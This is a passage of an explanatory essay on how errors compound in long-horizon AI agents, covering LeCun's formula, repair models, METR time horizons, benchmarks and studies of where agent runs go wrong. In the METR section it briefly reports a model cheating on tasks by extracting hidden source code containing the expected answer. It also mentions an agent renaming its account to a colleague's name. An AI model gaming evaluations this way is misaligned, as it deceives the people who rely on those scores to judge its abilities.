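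This is a reason to expect failures on unusual questions, but not to expect the same risk at every token. If LeCun is right about unusual questions, the errors in one run share a cause, so they are not independent. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are unfamiliar, with a rate of 5%. The average rate is 2.55%, and using it in the formula gives 27% success over 50 steps. The true figure is 51%, because 95% of the familiar tasks succeed and only 8% of the unfamiliar ones do. The overall success rate falls steeply at first, then more slowly once most of the unfamiliar tasks have failed.

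Errors can also cluster within a run. Take two rates reported for software-engineering agents: a wrong step follows a correct step 3.0% of the time, and follows another wrong step 40.4% of the time. Let w be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. Then

w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w
w = 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) ≈ 4.8%

If errors were independent and occurred at this average rate, the chance of 28 steps without one would be 0.952²⁸, or about 25%. With clustering, the error rate after a correct step is 3.0%. Every step in an error-free run follows a correct step, so the chance of such a run is 0.97²⁸, or about 43%. The average number of wrong steps per run is about 1.3 in both cases, but clustering concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

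This illustrative calculation assumes that the risk at each step depends only on the step before, that the run starts as if after a correct step, and that success means having no wrong steps. With clustering, the chance of a clean run still falls exponentially with length. Clustering only raises the base from 0.952 to 0.97, which extends the 50% horizon from 14 steps to 23.

Clustering also has a drawback, because a wrong step makes the next step more than 13 times as likely to be wrong. For a task that tolerates one isolated error but not several in a row, this could outweigh the benefit of more error-free runs.

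### Errors beyond repair

LeCun's slide illustrates the argument with a tree of all possible token sequences, which contains a smaller tree of correct answers. A sequence that leaves the smaller tree cannot get back in. This is true by definition, but the argument then depends on what counts as a correct answer.

The value of e depends on whether a correct answer may contain a mistake followed by its correction. If it may, a model that writes 75 for 3 × 24 is still inside the smaller tree, because it can go on to write "no, 72". Only a mistake with no correct continuation takes it outside, and such mistakes are much rarer than ordinary ones. If every mistake counts as leaving the tree, e is higher, but the model can return. The pessimistic conclusion requires e to be as high as the ordinary rate of mistakes and every departure to be permanent. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a similar observation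 by Gwern, that written reasoning can pass through a wrong answer and end at the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

A simple calculation shows how much repair can achieve. Let r be the share of errors that an agent repairs before they do any harm. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps and repairs none of them, it completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds about 78% of the time. Success still falls exponentially with length, but about ten times more slowly, so the success rate is back to 8% at 500 steps.

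Removing it takes a different kind of repair, in which an agent that has gone wrong keeps getting new chances to recover. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a blog post, proposes a model of this with two states, on track and off track. Let a be the chance of going off track at each step, and r now the chance of getting back on track at each step. If pₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

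pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a) × pₙ + r × (1 − pₙ)

For a run that starts on track, this gives

pₙ = r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) × (1 − a − r)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so success levels off at the first term, r/(a + r). The next table compares the three cases, with a 5% chance of an error at each step.

| Assumption about repair | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | practically 0% |
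| The agent repairs 90% of errors at once and the rest never | 78% | 8% |
| An agent that is off track has a 20% chance of recovering at each step | 80% | 80% |

The last row is the only one without exponential decay, and it depends on every error remaining repairable. An agent that emails an invoice to the wrong Maria cannot unsend it. If even a small, steady share of errors is irreversible, success again falls towards zero, although perhaps very slowly.

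Recovery also requires a trigger, so for a silent error such as the missing invoice 211, r may be close to zero at every step.

Miranda suggests comparing the two-state model with LeCun's formula on real data from systems in which a strict checker, such as the proof verifier Lean, accepts or rejects each piece of output. The post presents this hypothesis without results. Observed runs also cannot establish that an error was beyond repair. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody observed the agent recovering from the error.

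The disagreement is partly about which systems the argument covers. LeCun was still calling autoregressive language models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives three limitations of language models: the physical world is too unpredictable to forecast in every detail, the models lack an internal model of the world to plan with, and there will always be questions outside their training. The formula is not among them. He describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them as "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, an agent whose harness runs tests and returns error messages is not a pure language model either, and an argument about models that write without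 feedback does not directly apply to it.

### Steps that do not matter

The formula treats any run with a wrong step as a failure. But *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which examines agents that search for information and write up an answer, reports that 36.9% of their successful runs contained at least one error. Some agents had recovered from their errors, and others had reached the right answer despite relying on an unsupported claim.

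Errors were still more common in failed runs, making up 17.4% of the annotated passages, compared with 6.3% in successful runs. Tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate. A research agent that misreads one web page may find the same fact on another, but an agent that has to fill in every cell of a grid correctly fails if any cell is wrong.

The number of steps can be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent: it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to someone else. It then spent the last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A formula with n = 98 would treat every turn as equally risky,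 although the run had already failed before the waiting began.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also separate the length a task requires from the length of the run an agent produces. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If long runs fail more often than short ones, part of the reason may be that mistakes make runs longer. A fair test of the formula must therefore use the length the task requires.

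### How one error can affect every later step

The links between steps discussed so far have mostly helped the agent. Imitation learning theory describes how such links can also do harm. It addresses the same mismatch as exposure bias, in which a program trained on an expert's recorded decisions has to act in situations that its own decisions produced.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting damage can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the result in terms of mistakes. If a program imitating an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of acting alone.

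The square comes from adding up the consequences of the first mistake. Imagine a program that learns to steer a racing car from an expert who never leaves the track. At each step it has a chance ε of drifting off. Once it is on the grass, nothing it sees resembles its training, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong. A mistake at step t then costs about T − t steps, and

ε × (T − 1) + ε × (T − 2) + … + ε × 1 ≈ ε × T² / 2

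With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes per run. The worst-case average is about 5, within the bound of 10.

This result and LeCun's formula measure different things. In both versions of the example, the chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The versions differ in how much goes wrong in the other 10% of runs. How much goes wrong may matter more than the share of perfect runs when an agent is paid for each correct entry, or when each wrong action can damage something.

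Ross and colleagues also showed that the extra cost grows more slowly when the expert can recover quickly from the program's mistakes. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most u × T × ε. If the expert could get the car back on the track within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If a mistake spoils everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

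To lower the error rate in those situations, the DAgger method lets the program drive and asks the expert what the program should have done in each situation it reached. It then adds the answers to the training data and trains the program again. This gives the program examples of recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings of an expert driving flawlessly leave out.

#### When the square disappears

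Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth depends on details of the set-up, although researchers had long considered it a basic drawback of learning from recordings alone. They analysed programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more when it gave a lower probability to the expert's actual choice. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

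The table gives their results for an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Each entry shows how the gap between the expert's score and the learner's grows with the length H when the number of recordings is fixed.

| Scoring | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays within a fixed range, however long the task | No growth with H | In proportion to H |
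| Up to one point per step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

The gap grows with the square of the task's length only in the last cell. A language model uses the same parameters for every token and every step, and most agent tasks give a single score at the end for success or failure, so these tasks belong in the first cell, where the gap does not grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow as the tasks got longer. Foster and colleagues report that performance was also largely independent of length for text generated by transformers, with some complications.

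The theorem applies when the recordings a model learns from are as long as the task. It does not cover a model that learns from short examples and then has to run ten times as long, so it does not show that a given model can keep going indefinitely.

It also requires that the program be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert varies its choices, as the people who write training text do, the quadratic growth can return for tasks scored at every step, unless a condition similar to the ability to recover holds.

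#### When the model cannot match the expert

No language model can exactly reproduce the true distribution of its training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this mismatch brings error amplification back in ordinary next-token training. The amplification is avoidable in principle, but efficient algorithms can reduce it only to a limited extent.

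*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the cause. A model writes H tokens, each 0 or 1, and has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. In a common context, the tokens should be fair coin flips, which requires θ = 0. In a rare context, which occurs once in H times, every token should be 1, and a higher θ predicts that better.

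The best choice overall is θ = 0, which gives the wrong behaviour only in the rare context. But training adds up the loss over tokens. The rare context has a probability of 1/H but contains H badly predicted tokens, so its contribution to the expected loss stays constant as H grows. That contribution is enough to move θ to 1. The coin flips in the common context are then slightly biased, and over H tokens the bias adds up to a clear difference. Even with unlimited training data, the resulting error is larger than the best possible one by a factor proportional to H.

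For simple models of this type, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to roughly the square root of H. Ignoring constants, the factor for sequences of 10,000 tokens falls from 10,000 to about 100. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that has to return a model of the same type can guarantee a much smaller factor in general.

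These are worst cases for models far simpler than a transformer, and they measure how far the distribution of whole sequences is from the correct one. They show that length can magnify errors even when the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, but they do not predict how often an agent fails.

### Do longer chains amplify small disturbances?

A related line of theory treats reasoning as a quantity that changes from step to step and asks whether a small deviation grows or shrinks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, argue that it typically grows. In their model, each step multiplies the existing deviation by about ρ, the expansion rate, and adds fresh noise with variance σ². If ρ is greater than 1, early deviations grow geometrically. They calculate the number of steps after which the total exceeds a tolerance Ψ:

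N\* ≈ 1/(2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ × (e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²), where λ = ln ρ

In this formula e is the base of natural logarithms, not an error rate. If ρ is 1.1 and the tolerance is 100 times the noise variance, the limit is about 16 steps. Halving the noise variance extends it only to about 20, whereas halving the error rate in LeCun's formula would double the horizon. If the theory is right, making each step slightly more accurate helps much less than correcting course from time to time. The paper's system does this by having the model summarise its reasoning and restart from the summary when a measure of uncertainty gets too high.

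The weak point is the value of ρ, which Li and colleagues say is typically above 1 for complex tasks, but the formula needs a measured value to yield a real limit. If ρ is below 1, the same equations make old deviations fade instead, and the total noise settles at a fixed level. The formula also treats reasoning as a continuous quantity, even though written digits do not drift.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about a different disturbance, a change to the input. It proves that a chain with more steps can absorb a larger change while its output stays within an acceptable range. But even an infinitely long chain cannot remove the effect completely, possibly because the altered input remains in the context, where the model can read it again at every step.

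In experiments from *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, models had to reason in an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16. As the number of steps rose, the answers varied less, until the variation levelled off above zero. Stable answers can still be wrong, and accuracy could fall with more steps because harder questions tend to need longer chains.

The two theories are compatible. One describes a single disturbance at the start of a chain, and the other describes new noise at every step, which is closer to an agent's situation. Neither includes a measurement of how deviations grow or fade over the hundreds of steps an agent may take.

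## How success changes with task length in practice

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it rather than by the number of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which gives each model a time horizon in human working time. If a model's 50% time horizon is two hours, an agent using it should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may need much less time, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

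### METR's time horizons

The suite that METR used until mid-2026 has 228 tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

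ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the agent's chance of success, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β sets how much the odds of success shrink each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At the 80% horizon the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

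GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, and METR gives GPT-5 about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

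#### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to locate its limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

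*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks.

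In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the horizons depend on the figures for how long the tasks take people. The post found that an error in those figures as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long any one of them is.

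The score also depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In METR's report on the model (2026), the estimated 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

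### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed that METR's results follow the exponential formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves over each further stretch of a fixed length h:

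p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the same as the 50% horizon. The version that Forethought published gives one reason to expect this curve. A task may consist of many steps, each of which could end the attempt. On this account, an agent that has already completed hours of work is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first.

The model also predicts horizons at other levels of reliability. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and 13 minutes, and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes.

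#### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate by refitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machines survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's curve. The failure rate rises as the task goes on if k is greater than 1, and falls if k is less than 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. It was about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. More capable models failed less often overall, but their k was no lower.

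Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. The table shows the success rates each curve predicts for tasks shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The logistic column uses β = 0.6.

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Logistic |
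|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

A model with a falling failure rate predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones than Ord's first model does. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 15% of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about an hour and a half.

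The Weibull and logistic columns are close together, and METR's data do not clearly favour either curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones.

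Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents improve during a run rather than accumulate errors. The data cannot establish this because they record only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if no agent became less likely to fail as a run went on, as in the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

#### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

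Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single curve of difficulty against task length to the results of 26 models. The curve could take almost any shape, as long as tasks never got easier with length. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A constant failure rate cannot produce this flat stretch. With a half-life of 30 minutes, for example, success should fall from 95% to 50% across that range.

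Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor therefore doesn't always take the same gain in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted held-out data better than METR's did. The flat stretch may be a peculiarity of these 228 tasks, and a different suite could have its own.

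### Longer tasks are usually harder tasks

These curves all use human time to measure task length, but Hamilton points out that time and difficulty are strongly correlated in METR's data. A task that takes a person eight hours probably involves more decisions, and harder ones, than a task that takes eight minutes. Success may therefore fall with human time because there are more chances to err, because the steps are harder, or both.

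METR's definition of a task makes it difficult to separate the effect of task length from the effect of dependence between steps. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since people could share out the work. A typical long task in its suite is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only given what the agent has already tried. The definition therefore excludes errors that accumulate across unrelated jobs and favours tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

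METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability, not from runs on METR's tasks, and some staff requests may be impossible. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by task length, because the comparison is between tasks of supposedly equal length. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

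### Making the same task longer

Researchers can better isolate the effect of length by taking one kind of problem and adding more of the same steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues did this with multiplication. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits, and 4% when both had four. Long multiplication requires 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If each single-digit product had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would have fallen only to about 39%.

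Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a network of intermediate results, which let them distinguish a new mistake from a correct operation on a wrong input. They concluded that the models often matched fragments of calculations from training instead of applying a general method. The models predate reasoning models and had no calculator, so those percentages are dated, but they still show that accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts.

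#### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a similar test of reasoning models that used four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

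On small puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the correct procedure did not help. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

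Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that he later said had begun as a joke and contained errors. Three of its points were widely discussed:

- The largest Hanoi puzzles need more moves than the models had room to write, and some models said they were stopping for that reason.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed.
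- Models that failed to list the moves for 15 discs could write a short program that produced them.

The third point shows that the models could specify the solution, and that the test measured whether they could carry it out move by move. The first point does not explain every failure. Solving the puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, which fit within the limit, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 moves.

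Compounding errors may explain much of the apparent collapse. Suppose a model has an even chance of making a mistake within any 100 moves, which means it gets each move right about 99.3% of the time. It would then solve the puzzle about 81% of the time with five discs (31 moves), 41% with seven (127 moves), 17% with eight (255 moves) and 0.1% with ten (1,023 moves). A graph of success against the number of discs would seem to show a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size.

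The river-crossing results do not fit this account. The same model went wrong after about four moves in those puzzles, even when the whole solution took only 11. Either each move is harder to find, or the model had seen fewer examples of the river crossing in training. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles.

Later results support the view that execution was the limit. GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in one turn of Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, and a system that split the work among many small model calls solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

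#### HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents. Its benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. The count stays the same however many actions an agent takes, so failed attempts cannot make a task look longer.

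They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts further necessary steps into a task, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task, or two or three more filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one, which METR's definition rules out. Joining them also adds some work. For example, a robot that has stacked one set of blocks may have to check that it did not knock them over while handling the next.

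The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell as tasks got longer in all four settings, but the drop came at different lengths. Web agents could remain reliable at lengths where robot agents were already failing. For example, a robot might reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when the task required three consecutive moves.

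Small error rates compounding over three moves would not explain the robot's near-zero success rate, although Wang and colleagues describe such declines this way. If one move succeeds 95% of the time, three in a row should succeed 86% of the time. For the success rate over three moves to fall close to zero, each move would have to fail most of the time. Something about the longer task must have made the individual moves less likely to succeed.

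A language model labelled the causes of failed runs, and its labels agreed closely with those of experts on a sample of 40 runs. As tasks got longer, a growing share of failures involved bad plans or forgotten constraints. This suggests that longer tasks do more than repeat the same small risk, since a short task gives an agent little to plan or forget.

#### LongCoT

*LongCoT*, also from 2026, tests long reasoning without an agent's tools. It has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires a network of steps that takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The leading models when the benchmark came out could do each step on its own, but GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models have since been replaced, so these scores are a baseline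 rather than the current limit.

A model can score low here even if its individual steps are very accurate. If a problem had 100 steps and all had to be right, a success rate of 9.8% would require a step accuracy of 97.7%. With 1,000 steps, it would require 99.8%. The overall score cannot show whether a model made rare slips in a sound plan or lost track of the plan.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

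A 50% success rate can describe an agent that is unpredictable on every task, or one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. In METR's data, GPT-5 falls between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is around its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

GPT-5 reliably passes a third of the tasks and fails another third however often it tries. If it has an even chance on each of the remaining tasks, it would pass all six attempts on about 34% of all tasks and at least one attempt on about 66%. If it had an even chance on every task, the figures would be 2% and 98%. Running the agent again is therefore less useful than its average success rate suggests, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it always fails.

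In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, GPT-4o handled about 61% of simulated retail requests correctly on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% correctly in all eight attempts. The second figure matters more to a shop that receives the same kind of request every day.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models on two benchmarks to see whether newer models had closed this gap. They measured whether agents give the same result on repeated runs, cope with small changes to the task and fail predictably, and how much harm their failures do. Accuracy had risen much more than reliability. A time horizon, which averages over runs and tasks, can therefore grow without an equal gain in consistency.

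### Independent errors as a baseline

The exponential formula is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. Researchers can measure step accuracy on short tasks, calculate the success rate to expect on a longer task if errors are independent, and compare it with the measured rate. This distinguishes two cases that would otherwise both look like a decline. A measured rate below the baseline, as in GPT-4's multiplication, means that steps get less reliable as the task grows. A rate above it, as on METR's longest tasks compared with Ord's curve, suggests that models correct some of their errors or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones.

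Another view is that some runs stay on course and others derail. The consistency results support this division, but mainly between tasks. When GPT-5 fails the same task six times out of six, a chance slip at some step is unlikely to be the cause. Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for repeated runs of one model on one task being more alike than independent draws, even after accounting for the task's difficulty.

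Derailment within a run is harder to detect from success rates, because the chance of a run without mistakes is the same whether a mistake affects one step or ruins every later one. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of the individual steps.

No formula yet predicts an agent's success on long tasks from its success on short ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory could do so. One obstacle is that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so step accuracy and the curve of success against task length both depend on the harness as well as the model.

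## Where errors begin in real agent runs, and why they go unnoticed

In 2026, three groups of researchers read whole trajectories to find the step where each run went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July), mentioned earlier, covers coding agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September) adds software engineering and science. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues, November), the source of the "Alex Turner" example, examines teams of agents.

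### What counts as the starting error

| Study | Runs | Starting error | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on terminal tasks | The "decisive error" that determined the failure, judged with the whole run in view | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a draft, and two people checked and finalised it |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 in software engineering, 102 in bioinformatics | The "first mistake", the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at that point | Two people, with a third to settle disagreements |
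| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering questions | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure | Claude, with a separate instance for each run |

These definitions can pick out different steps in the same run. Suppose the invoice agent attaches the wrong file to a draft email, replaces it with the right one, and then sends the email to the wrong Maria. The wrong attachment is the first mistake, although it did no harm. The decisive error is choosing the wrong Maria. If an earlier plan had already named her, Wang and colleagues would trace the fault to that plan.

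Wang and colleagues measured how much the definition of an error's starting point matters, using 88 of their runs in which people had labelled the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The starting point under their own definition was the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the labelled step.

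This comparison is also the main check on Claude's labels, since no person used Wang and colleagues' method to annotate the same runs. The other two studies report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. In *Failure as a Process*, agreement on the timing of errors was at least 0.94, but both annotators started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

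#### Shared runs and older models

The July and September studies are not independent. Both took many of their trajectories from a collection released in April with *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). That collection supplied 71.4% of the data for *Failure as a Process*, and two researchers worked on both papers. Rahman and colleagues took their terminal and software-engineering runs from the *CodeTracer* collection and one other. Where the two studies agree about terminal tasks, the teams were largely reading the same agents' work, though neither study reports how many individual runs they share.

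The agents are also old by the standards of late 2026. The shared collection used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, and *Failure as a Process* added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. Its agents solved 19% to 45% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. Rahman and colleagues report 81.8% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on a later version of the same benchmark. Newer agents therefore fail less often, and their remaining failures may have a different mix of causes.

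### Early errors and late signs

The tasks in *Failure as a Process* come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works by typing commands and a program tests the final state of the computer. In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error and two later points. Lock-in is the point after which they saw no correct recovery, and the first visible sign is the first output that reveals the failure.

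Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into failure by about step 12. Among runs with a visible sign of failure, half had shown it by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The time between the decisive error and lock-in is the repair window. Medians of 7 and 12 seem to leave five steps for a repair, but the median window was only one step. Both figures can be right, because the run in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of another. Five invented runs show how this works:

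| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Repair window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 2 | 0 steps |
| B | Step 4 | Step 16 | 12 steps |
| C | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| D | Step 11 | Step 12 | 1 step |
| E | Step 20 | Step 20 | 0 steps |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

Run B's long window makes the median lock-in later, but most windows are still short. The real runs varied similarly. About 39% locked in at the same step as the decisive error, 43.9% had a window of at least three steps, and 239 runs, about a fifth, had one longer than ten steps.

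#### The failed "cd" command

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git records.

- **Step 2.** The agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The command printed nothing. The agent took this as success, but it was still in the folder `/app`. This was the decisive error.
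- **Step 6.** It ran git commands to set up a branch, again saw no output, and started on the site. The annotators placed lock-in here.
- **Steps 7 to 22.** It wrote every page of the site in `/app`. No error message appeared.
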